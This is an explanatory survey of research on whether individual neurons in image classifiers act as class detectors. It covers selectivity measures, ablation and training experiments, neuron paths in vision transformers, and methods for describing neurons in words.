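A top-100 list only covers the high threshold. At the low threshold, the hit rate and false-alarm rate both look reasonable, but 98% of the images above it are not ladybirds, because ImageNet has almost a thousand other photographs for every one of a ladybird. If the probe set had 20 equally common classes and the two rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 2% to 49%. Precision therefore depends on the probe set as well as the neuron.

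### Single filters and PASCAL classes

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, made the same argument about cats. Even if the ten images that excite a filter most are all cats, we don't know how it responds to other cats. By their definition, a "grandmother cell" for cats must respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. They measured this with average precision, which ranks all images by the filter's response and averages the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and a filter with random responses scores roughly the share of images that belong to the class.

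They tested AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, and concentrated on the 256 filters of its fifth convolutional layer. The images were objects cut out of PASCAL photographs, which removed most of the background. For most of the 20 classes, the precision of even the five best filters dropped sharply at modest recall. They found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats.

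Agrawal and colleagues then measured how many filters it takes to recognise a class. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones. The table gives, for some classes, the number of filters needed to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision obtained with all 256.

| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
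|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

After further training on PASCAL, a single filter was enough to reach 50% for bicycles as well. But 50% is easy to reach, especially for "person", because people are by far the most common objects in PASCAL and even a random filter has an advantage on that class. At 90%, bicycles need about as many filters as most other classes. These filter counts are upper limits, since ranking filters by weight does not always find the smallest sufficient set.

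The 50 most useful filters for one class overlapped little with those for another, although related classes shared more. Agrawal and colleagues see this as further evidence of a distributed code. The low overlap only partly fits that idea, because classes that rely on shared features should share many filters. The results suggest that each class depends on a few dozen filters, many of which differ from those used by other classes.

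Another of their experiments casts doubt on top-image lists in general. They replaced every response above zero with 1, which removed all information about how strongly a filter responded. Average precision on PASCAL photographs fell from 65.6% to 60.8% for the fifth convolutional layer, and only from 74.1% to 73.7% for the last hidden layer. A linear classifier therefore gets most of its usable information from whether a neuron responds at all, whereas a top-100 list depends entirely on how strongly it responds.

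The trend across layers is better supported. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the entropy of the class labels at every threshold and found that class selectivity still increased from the first layer to the seventh. The similar trends in VGG16 and VGG-M are therefore unlikely to come only from looking at the top 100.

### The Monarch butterfly neurons

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues applied several measures of selectivity to the same neurons. They ran AlexNet on the ImageNet training set and kept the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. They recorded 233 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer, 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7).

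One of the measures was precision among the top 60 images. Zhou and colleagues had introduced it in 2015, and called a neuron an object detector if its precision was above 75%. Another was the mean-based selectivity index:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

where $\mu_A$ is the neuron's mean response to its favourite class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its mean response to all other images. By these standards AlexNet has some very selective neurons. In fc7, 14 neurons had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487, two thirds of the sample, had a mean-based index above 0.9.

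Gale and colleagues also measured recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that excite the neuron more than every image from other classes. A true grandmother cell would score 1. The highest score in the sample was 0.08, for neuron 255 in fc7. Its top class is the Monarch butterfly, with a top-image precision of 0.97, but at least one image from another class excited it more than 92% of the Monarch images did. Recall was similarly low when 5% of the images above the threshold were allowed to come from other classes.

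Neuron 1199 in fc6 also responds most strongly to Monarchs, which make up 59 of its top 60 images. But the probe set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that selects only those 60 images has a hit rate of 5%. The neuron's responses to Monarchs cover its entire range, and 72 Monarch images produce no response.

A lower threshold detects more butterflies. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Neuron 1199 reached 0.82, and the best neuron, also one for Monarchs, reached 0.91. They report that more than 99% of the images above these thresholds showed something other than the neuron's class. The false-alarm rate is the share of all images of other classes that are above the threshold, and it is at most 9% for the neuron that reached 0.91.

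The published figure is probably a little too high. Nine per cent of the other photographs is about 65,000, so even if all 1,241 Monarchs were also above the threshold, 98% of the images above it would not be Monarchs, which is still very poor precision. But the neuron responds above its threshold to more than nine in ten Monarchs and to fewer than one in ten other images, so it clearly carries information about the class.

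Gale and colleagues tested whether newer networks were different by examining 49 neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. No neuron had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, and the GoogLeNet neuron with the best Network Dissection score among those trained on ImageNet had none.

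Network Dissection's criterion for a detector is lenient. The overlap between the neuron's active region and the region showing the concept only has to exceed 4% of their combined area. Two regions of 1,000 pixels each would meet it with 77 pixels in common. Still, the best-scoring VGG-16 neurons responded more strongly to buses than to other images. One had a mean response of 157.6 to buses and 15.2 to everything else.

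Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They contrast these networks with small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Some units in the recurrent networks responded more strongly to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it. These units appeared only when the network had to hold several words in memory at once, perhaps because overlapping patterns would otherwise have blended together. An image classifier processes one photograph at a time, so it may not require such units, although the recurrent networks were also far smaller, which could contribute to the difference.

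### Why these neurons had high scores

A neuron can pass the 75% test with 46 Monarchs among its top 60 images, fewer than 4% of the Monarchs in the probe set. The rest could produce any response too weak to reach the top 60 without changing the result.

The mean-based index takes every image into account, but it is misleading when most responses are zero. If a single ladybird excites a neuron and no other image does, the index is 1, the same as for a perfect ladybird detector. Neuron 582 in fc6 has an index of 0.93, yet its most common class makes up only 1% of its top 100 images. The index can also be low for a neuron that separates classes perfectly. If every ladybird produces a response of 0.9 and every other image produces 0.8, the index is only 0.06, although a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two groups.

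A neuron can have a high index for more than one class. The first neuron in fc7 has an index of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", while the most common class among its top images is "orangutan". Across fc7, the average index is 0.848 for a neuron's best class and 0.831 for its second-best.

Gale and colleagues also counted the distinct classes among each neuron's top 100 images, the number that determines the label-based selectivity index. This count correlated at −0.68 with top-image precision, but only at −0.22 with maximum informedness and −0.19 with recall at 95% precision. The label-based index is therefore a poor guide to how well a neuron separates a class from everything else.

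Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested this weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took a correct description of a neuron and doubled the number of images it applied to by adding random wrong ones. A sound measure should then give a lower score. Checking only the top images never lowered the score, because those images still fitted the description. They call this measure recall because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Measures that passed included correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

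Short lists of top images are still common. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from a neuron's top 20 images whether it responds to one feature or several. It sensibly validates this approach with a prediction task on held-out data.

### Classes, objects and the husky neuron

The claim that a network has no object detectors is stronger than the claim that it has no detectors of ImageNet classes. Zhou and colleagues asked people what a neuron's top images had in common, so a neuron for lamps could count as an object detector regardless of the class labels. For AlexNet, Gale and colleagues used ImageNet classes instead of these judgements, which makes neurons for broader categories less likely to count.

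Suppose we test the perfect dog detector described earlier as a whippet detector, with all classes equally common. Its hit rate is 100% and its false-alarm rate is 12%, so its informedness is 0.88, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold are not whippets. These figures are close to those of the Monarch neurons, so we can't tell from them whether a neuron is a poor detector of one class or a perfect detector of something broader.

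Another experiment by Gale and colleagues partly addresses this objection. For each neuron, they used a separate network to generate 100 pictures that strongly excited it, and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. Volunteers could give broad answers such as "fish". At least 80% of them said yes for only 4.3% of the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% of the output neurons. However, volunteers had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the experiment provides little evidence about neurons that respond to simpler features. The results also depend on how recognisable the generated pictures are.

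How good a detector has to be is partly a question of terminology, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge. One could require perfect separation, or only a threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms, meaning that recall and precision are both above 50%. Gale and colleagues measure recall at 95% and 100% precision, which is much stricter, so a neuron with low recall on their measures could still meet the 50% standard.

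Even a neuron trained for a particular class can fail the strictest test. Bykov and colleagues found that ResNet18's "Siberian husky" output neuron peaks on a "dogsled" photograph, so its recall at perfect precision is zero, lower than that of the best Monarch neuron. The network could still classify the photograph correctly, because it compares the outputs of all 1,000 output neurons for that photograph rather than one neuron's outputs across photographs.

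The photograph shows several dogs, so the mismatch may come more from its single label than from the neuron. But Bykov and colleagues also noticed high responses to snowy backgrounds, which suggests that the neuron has partly learned to respond to snow. They warn against judging a neuron by one image and prefer to divide the probe set into blocks and take the image with the strongest response from each. With 100 blocks of 500 photographs, this gives 100 images and makes the list less dominated by the most extreme responses.

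### Neurons for sky, vehicles and eyes

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) gives more favourable evidence for single neurons. Bird studied autoencoders, networks that learn without class labels to compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. One was trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

In Bird's method, the responses of a whole layer to one image form a vector, and each neuron corresponds to a direction. Bird's neurons are not the usual units, but directions singled out by a specially designed activation function. The method rotates a cone, like the beam of a spotlight, through the plane of two such directions and counts the share of images whose vectors fall inside it:

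$$f(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of images with } \hat d \cdot \hat b(\theta) \ge \epsilon}{\text{number of all images}}$$

Here $\hat d$ is an image's vector scaled to length 1, $\hat b(\theta)$ is the direction of the beam, and $\epsilon$ sets the beam's width. Bird set $\epsilon$ to 0.75 for the CIFAR neurons. When the beam points along a neuron's direction, an image counts only if that neuron supplies at least 56% of the squared length of the image's vector. An image can be on a neuron's top-100 list without the neuron dominating the layer's response in this way.

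Bird found three neurons with recognisable preferences. One had a strong negative response to ships and aeroplanes and a positive response to most animals, apparently depending on how much sky or water was in the picture. Another responded positively to trucks, cars, aeroplanes and ships, and negatively to dogs and cats. The third responded to dogs, frogs and cats, and also to cars, which Bird tentatively attributes to eyes and headlights. None of these patterns appeared before training or along randomly chosen directions.

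These results support the idea that single neurons can respond to meaningful categories, although other neurons in the network showed no such preference. They are not evidence of class detectors, because each neuron responds to several classes and Bird gives no hit or false-alarm rates. Bird also picked the neurons by hand, interpreted them subjectively, and calls the findings preliminary.

Sparse autoencoders may also contain class detectors, since they are designed to separate mixed features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared six types of sparse autoencoder with their own new method on CLIP and DINOv2. For each class in six image datasets, they tested how well each method's most informative unit, out of about 12,000, separated that class from the others.

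For six of the seven methods, the average area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.42 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The other method averaged only 0.24. Using five units instead of one raised the averages to between 0.46 and 0.57. These units carry a good deal of information about classes, but the best unit for a class is usually far from a reliable detector of it.

A neuron can also matter for a class by being less active on images of that class. The units that Zhang selected for their effect on a class score include some that lower it. In the unpruned network, an image of the class excited a selected unit more than an image of another class did in only about 35% of comparisons, on average. Many of the selected units were therefore less active for the class they affected than for other classes. Their top images would come mainly from those other classes, so a class count would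 not reveal their role.

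## Training ResNets to have more or less class-selective neurons

A neuron can help a network recognise ladybirds even if it detects them poorly, and a good ladybird detector can be useless if its output has little effect on later layers. Top images and hit rates don't show how much a neuron contributes, because they only record when it is active. To find out whether class-selective neurons matter, researchers have removed them from trained networks and trained new networks that contain hardly any.

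### The mean-based selectivity index

Most of these experiments use the mean-based selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. As a reminder, it is the difference between a neuron's mean response to its favourite class and its mean response to the other classes, divided by the sum of the two. It is 0 if all classes excite the neuron equally on average, and 1 if only one class excites it at all. For a convolutional channel, the response to an image is the mean of the activation map. Here are two invented neurons and their mean responses to four classes:

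| Neuron | Ladybird | Strawberry | Airliner | Whippet | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.14 |

For neuron D, the other three classes have a mean of 1, so the index is 5/7. For neuron E it is 1/7.

This index, which is based on mean responses, can be lower or higher than one based on the labels of a neuron's top images. Suppose a neuron's response is 10 for 100 of the 1,000 ladybird images in a probe set, and 1 for every other image. Its top 100 images are all ladybirds, so its label-based index is 1. But its mean response to ladybirds is only 1.9, so its mean-based index is 0.31. The perfect dog detector from earlier has a label-based index of only 0.32. Its mean-based index is 0.79, because the other 119 breeds make up just 12% of the 999 classes in the comparison.

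### Removing neurons from trained networks

The simplest way to test a neuron's importance is to ablate it, by setting its output to zero for every image, and measure how much worse the network performs. Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. If selective neurons were especially important, removing them should reduce performance the most.

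In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying a network through them could be misleading.

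In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a neuron affected accuracy on each class. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50%. More than half of the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer, when removed individually, caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class.

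The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will usually be above zero by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared neurons with random directions, each a random mix of all the neurons in a layer. Removing a random direction hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a neuron did. The more selective a neuron was, the more its removal hurt the worst-affected class and the less it hurt overall accuracy.

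The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Removing a neuron that matters only for youth hostels can lower the average accuracy over 365 classes by at most 0.27 points, even if the network then misclassifies every youth hostel. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 0.1 points. This explains the ImageNet result better than the CIFAR-10 result, since losing one of CIFAR-10's ten classes could lower the average by 10 points.

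Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a neuron's selectivity for each class, which class would be harmed most by removing that neuron. The classifier was right for 38% of the neurons in two networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity therefore helps predict a neuron's function, but not reliably.

### Redundant neurons

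Single-neuron ablation is hard to interpret when several neurons carry the same information. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives the example of two neurons that always produce the same output. Both may be highly informative, but removing either one can have little effect because the other remains. In another example, an image belongs to the class exactly when only one of two neurons is active. Neither neuron carries any information alone, so any measure of single neurons would miss both.

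For this reason, Amjad and colleagues removed many neurons one after another, in order of how informative or selective they were. They used fully connected networks and averaged the results over 35 to 50 trained copies of each. In the CIFAR-10 network's fourth hidden layer, which had 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 before the network lost its ability to classify, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

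When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of the whole network together, selectivity was at best a weak guide to importance. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most selective neurons usually did more damage than removing random ones. Deeper layers have more selective neurons but also more redundancy, so pooling the layers hides the relationship within each one, an example of Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues therefore advise against comparing selectivity across layers, which counts against reading the trends in VGG16 and VGG-M as differences in how important neurons are.

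Morcos and colleagues found a negative relationship within early layers too, so Simpson's paradox cannot be the whole explanation. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's responses during training, may account for some of the difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation makes neurons less selective.

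The results agree more closely when several neurons are removed at once. Zhou and colleagues picked the neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five of them lowered that accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random neurons made almost no difference.

### Penalising selectivity during training

Ablation has another limitation. During training, every neuron adjusts to the presence of the others, so removing one afterwards doesn't show whether the network could have learned to do without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

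$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean-based index averaged over the neurons of each layer and then over the layers, so that wide late layers don't dominate. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the first term is 0.69. With $\alpha = -1$ and an average index of 0.35, the second term adds 0.35.

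Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and a ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10. For every value of $\alpha$ they trained 20 copies with different random starting weights. They left out the output layer because it has to be class-selective. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Average index | Test accuracy |
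|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 → 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | Cut about 2.5-fold from 0.22 | No change |
| ResNet20 | Cut about 20-fold from 0.22 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16 | Cut 5-fold from 0.35 | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16 | Cut 10-fold from 0.35 | About 1% lower |

An index of 0.01, roughly what remained after the 20-fold cut, means the favourite class excites a neuron only 2% more than the others do on average. A network of such neurons loses only two points of accuracy, which is strong evidence that selective neurons are largely unnecessary for this task. The gain for ResNet18 is less general, since neither CIFAR10 network improved.

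Rewarding selectivity made all three networks less accurate. ResNet18's accuracy dropped at the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried, and fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. In ResNet20, many neurons stopped responding to any image, which could have explained the loss. Replacing the ReLU with a version that weakens negative sums instead of blocking them revived all of these neurons, but accuracy still collapsed.

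They also considered whether some neurons' index rose only because they responded to very few images, like the earlier neuron that only a single ladybird excites. Such neurons were too rare to explain the loss of accuracy. At $\alpha = 0.7$, most neurons in ResNet20 still responded to over 80% of the images, although accuracy had already fallen by 5%.

### Selectivity hidden between neurons

A network could keep the penalty low and still be selective. Suppose one neuron responds with 5 to every ladybird and with 4 to everything else, and a second neuron always responds with 4. Their selectivity indices are 0.11 and 0. If the next layer subtracts the second from the first, it gets a perfectly selective signal of 1 for ladybirds and 0 for everything else. The selectivity would then lie in a direction that combines the two neurons rather than in either neuron alone.

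Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether selectivity had only moved to other directions. First, they used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the responses of two layers regardless of how those responses are mixed among the neurons. If selectivity had only moved, a penalised network should differ from an ordinary one no more than two penalised networks differ from each other. They differed by more than that in ResNet20 at every strength of the penalty, and in ResNet18 at every strength but the weakest. So the penalty did more than remix the responses, but the comparison doesn't measure how much selectivity was left.

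For the other, more direct check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity, after subtracting the lowest response along each direction. This search would detect a ladybird signal like the one in the example. The highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did reduce selectivity in general. But it always stayed above the selectivity of the neurons themselves, and it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. This is unsurprising near the output, since the output layer has to separate the classes using combinations of neurons.

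Penalising class selectivity in only the first three layers or only the last three gave similar results. In ResNet18, accuracy improved more when the penalty applied to the first three. In ResNet20, penalising the first three made little difference, and penalising the last three lowered accuracy.

### The first epoch of training

Training produces selective neurons in early layers, which is odd if those layers can do without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracks the mean-based index over 90 epochs of training a ResNet50 on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through all the training photographs. The paper numbers the network's four groups of layers as modules 4 to 7.

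Selectivity jumped in all four modules during the first epoch, after training on only about a fifth of the photographs. It stayed high in module 7, but in modules 4 to 6 it fell over the next few epochs and then settled. The final averages were about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. These values fit the general trend of later layers being more selective, but that trend arises partly because early layers lose selectivity they had at first.

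Ranadive and colleagues then removed neurons at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In modules 4 and 6, this did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. The pattern was less clear in module 5. They conclude that selective neurons support the network's decisions early in training and are left over afterward. But in modules 4 to 6, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, including the first. Removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones only in module 7.

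They also applied the penalty from Leavitt and Morcos to modules 4 to 6, with $\alpha = -20$. Applying it from the start of training lowered accuracy, which did not recover in 60 epochs. When the penalty began after the first epoch or later, accuracy was almost as high as without it. A mild penalty of $\alpha = -1$ made little difference even from the start, so they did not reproduce the gain seen with ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet.

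This is good evidence that the first epoch is special, but weaker evidence that the network needs selective neurons then. At $\alpha = -20$, an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the loss of 6.9 from guessing among 1,000 classes. A penalty of that size could disrupt the first steps of learning in other ways, and Ranadive and colleagues did not compare it with a different penalty of similar strength. The network also recovered by about epoch 20 when they switched the penalty off after four epochs. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs lowered accuracy too.

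Their explanation for the early jump is more speculative. In the first epochs, early and late modules respond very similarly, which suggests that the network is still close to a linear function. Early neurons might then learn crude class signals that later layers can use directly. If so, a class-selective neuron in an early layer of a trained network might be left over from a strategy the network no longer uses, and we couldn't tell this from its top images.

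### Neuron paths in vision transformers

More recent work looks for the neurons that produced the network's answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, select one MLP neuron in each layer to maximize their combined influence on the probability of the correct class. They call this chain a neuron path. In ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers, a path contains 12 of the 36,864 MLP neurons.

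To score a set of $N$ neurons, they scale the neurons' values together from zero up to their actual values $\bar{w}_n$, and add up how strongly the probability $F$ reacts along the way:

$$\text{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar{w}_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar{w}_1, \dots, \alpha\bar{w}_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scaling factor and is unrelated to the penalty above. The search goes through the layers in order and adds the neuron that raises the score most, so it may miss the best path overall. The score is not a change in probability, because the formula multiplies each neuron's value by the other neurons' gradients as well as its own. For one model the average score was 1.0086, and a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

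Removing the neurons is a better test. Wang and colleagues set the neurons on each image's path to zero and, for comparison, did the same with the most active neuron in each layer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. MAE-B-16 has nearly the same structure as ViT-B-16 but first learned to fill in missing parts of images.

| Model | Most active neurons removed | Neuron path removed |
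|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −26.50 |

In the three ViT models, removing the most active neurons made practically no difference, which suggests that highly active neurons aren't necessarily important. This doesn't apply directly to lists of top images, because the most active neuron in a layer may respond strongly to every photograph, whereas a top-image list compares a neuron's response to one photograph with its responses to others.

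Wang and colleagues then counted, for each ImageNet class, how often each neuron appeared in the paths of its 50 validation images. The result resembles a class-count vector, but it lists the neurons used for a class instead of the classes that excite a neuron. At most layers, a few neurons appeared far more often than the rest. Classes with similar meanings also had similar counts, as measured by cosine similarity. The evidence is a set of examples that the reader has to judge by eye. Some similarity would be expected anyway, because photographs of similar things produce similar responses throughout a network.

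They also found that a network could keep much of its accuracy with very few MLP neurons. When they kept only the five neurons per layer that appeared most often in the paths for a class and set the others to zero, accuracy on new images of that class was 54.1%. Choosing the five by activity gave 53.2%, so activity was almost as good a guide as influence here. These figures make the network seem to need fewer neurons than it does, because choosing which ones to keep requires knowing the correct class.

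Larger groups of neurons have larger effects. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identifies connected groups of neurons that represent a concept. Removing these groups from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

### What excites a neuron and what it does

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow two terms from neuroscience. They use "receptive field" broadly to mean the input that drives a neuron, and "projective field" to mean the neuron's effect on the output. A class description covers only the receptive field. If 60 of the 100 images that most excite a neuron are of ladybirds, the neuron responds to something common in photographs of ladybirds. Its effect on the output might be to raise the score for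 ladybirds, lower the score for strawberries, or duplicate what twenty other neurons do.

Melander and colleagues found that highly active channels in ResNet50 can lower the score of the class the network chooses. In early layers, the same channel often raises the score from some parts of the image and lowers it from others by a similar amount. In later layers, these positive and negative effects are less closely linked.

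In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron in a small digit network that is highly active for images of a 3 but adds little to the score for "3". They traced all 16,384 routes from this neuron through the next two layers. Many routes had a strong effect, but the positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out. They chose this neuron because its activity and its effect didn't match, so the example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

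Selectivity for something other than a class can also be misleading. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identifies 36 neurons in an image-reconstruction transformer that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise. Restoring only these neurons to their noise-free values did not improve the reconstruction.

Measuring how channels affect the output gives better control over a network than measuring their activity. Melander and colleagues looked for groups of channels in ResNet50 that tend to affect the output together, and picked the group most closely associated with each class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the "black widow" spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they grouped channels by activity instead, they had to remove more of them to eliminate a class.

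## Replacing class names with text descriptions of neurons

A list of classes can't express a property such as spots, or a scene such as snow behind an animal. Since 2017, researchers have developed methods for describing neurons in words that don't depend on the dataset's classes. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of counts and can cover more kinds of neuron, but they are harder to compare with each other.

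### From labelled regions to free text

Network Dissection replaced labels for whole photographs with labels for regions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes Broden, a collection that covers 1,197 concepts and merges several datasets in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. Software then labelled every pixel with one of eleven colour names.

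For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the region above this level. It then compares the marked region $M_k(x)$ of neuron $k$ with the region $L_c(x)$ that shows concept $c$, adding up the pixels over all images $x$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

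A concept's score is the number of pixels in both the neuron's marked regions and the concept's regions, divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 10,000 pixels, grass covers 30,000, and 6,000 pixels belong to both. The score for "grass" is 6,000/34,000, or about 0.18. The neuron is named after its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

Marking a fixed 0.5% of the pixels for each neuron limits the scores for common concepts. The eleven colours together cover all the pixels, so each covers 9% on average. Even if a neuron's marked regions lay entirely within a colour of that size, its score would be about 0.5/9, or 0.056. A neuron for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels could never reach 0.04.

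Many neurons don't fit a single concept. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection with compositional explanations, which are logical formulas such as "cat OR dog". The method searches for the formula whose matching image regions overlap most with the regions where the neuron is strongly active. This formula covers only the strongest activations, so a later version divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a formula for each. Together, the formulas for one neuron can contain 15 concepts, which *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* fairly describes as hard to understand.

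In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed list of concepts with MILAN, a method that writes a short phrase for each neuron. It described one neuron as "grass around animals" because the neuron responded to grass near animals but not to grass alone. To train MILAN, they showed people the 15 image regions that most strongly activated each of about 20,000 neurons and collected three descriptions per neuron.

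People often write descriptions that are correct but vague, such as "text" for a neuron that responds only to text on screens. MILAN therefore looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of top regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe them as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron. Suppose these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05 for "text", and 0.02 and 0.001 for "text on screens". With $\lambda = 1$, only the ratio matters, and "text on screens" wins by 20 to 2. Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 because higher values tended to produce clumsy phrases, and with that setting "text" would win in this example.

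MILAN's descriptions of neurons in networks it was not trained on were closer to human descriptions than Network Dissection's labels were. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN also made some mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

### How LINE searches for a description

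MILAN describes the images it is given but doesn't test the description on new ones. LINE, the 2026 method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, runs such tests as part of its search for a description.

LINE starts with a table of one neuron's activations for 1,000 ImageNet classes, with one row per class and 50 photographs in each row. The average of each row measures how strongly the neuron responds to that class. LINE puts the five highest-scoring class names on a scoreboard, and adds five random ones to encourage a wider search. It then rescores all ten using generated images, so that their scores are comparable with those of later proposals.

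Next, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the scoreboard, but no images, and proposes a new concept of one to three words. In one example from its instructions, a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a dalmatian have high scores, and the sample answer is "polka dots". An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then makes five pictures of the proposed concept with varying camera angles and lighting. LINE runs them through the network under study and uses the neuron's mean activation as the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE scores that too. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's description.

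Zaigrajew and colleagues show every step for neuron 1255 of a ResNet50 trained to recognise places. The neuron's first scoreboard included "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35).

| Round | Proposed concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | Bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
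| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
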